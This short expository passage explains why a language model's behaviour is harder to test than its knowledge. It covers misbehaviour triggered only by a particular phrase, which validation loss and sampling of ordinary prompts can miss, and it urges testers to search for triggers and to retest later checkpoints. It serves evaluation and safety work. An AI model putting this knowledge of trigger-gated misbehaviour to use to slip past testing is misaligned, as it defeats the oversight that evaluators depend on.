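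Behaviours are harder to test than knowledge, because the validation loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it does when it writes or acts. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and the phrase never occurs in the validation text, the misbehaviour doesn't affect the measured loss. Running the model on ordinary prompts can only roughly limit how often it misbehaves. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no misbehaviour, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. A behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts could easily go undetected, yet it would appear about 100 times in 100 million such prompts.

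Testers can do better by searching for the conditions that trigger the behaviour, but they have to guess what those conditions are. Splitting the loss by domain or by groups of examples can suggest where to look. New features can form and fine-tuning can change old ones, so testers need to repeat the tests on later checkpoints and on the version people will use.
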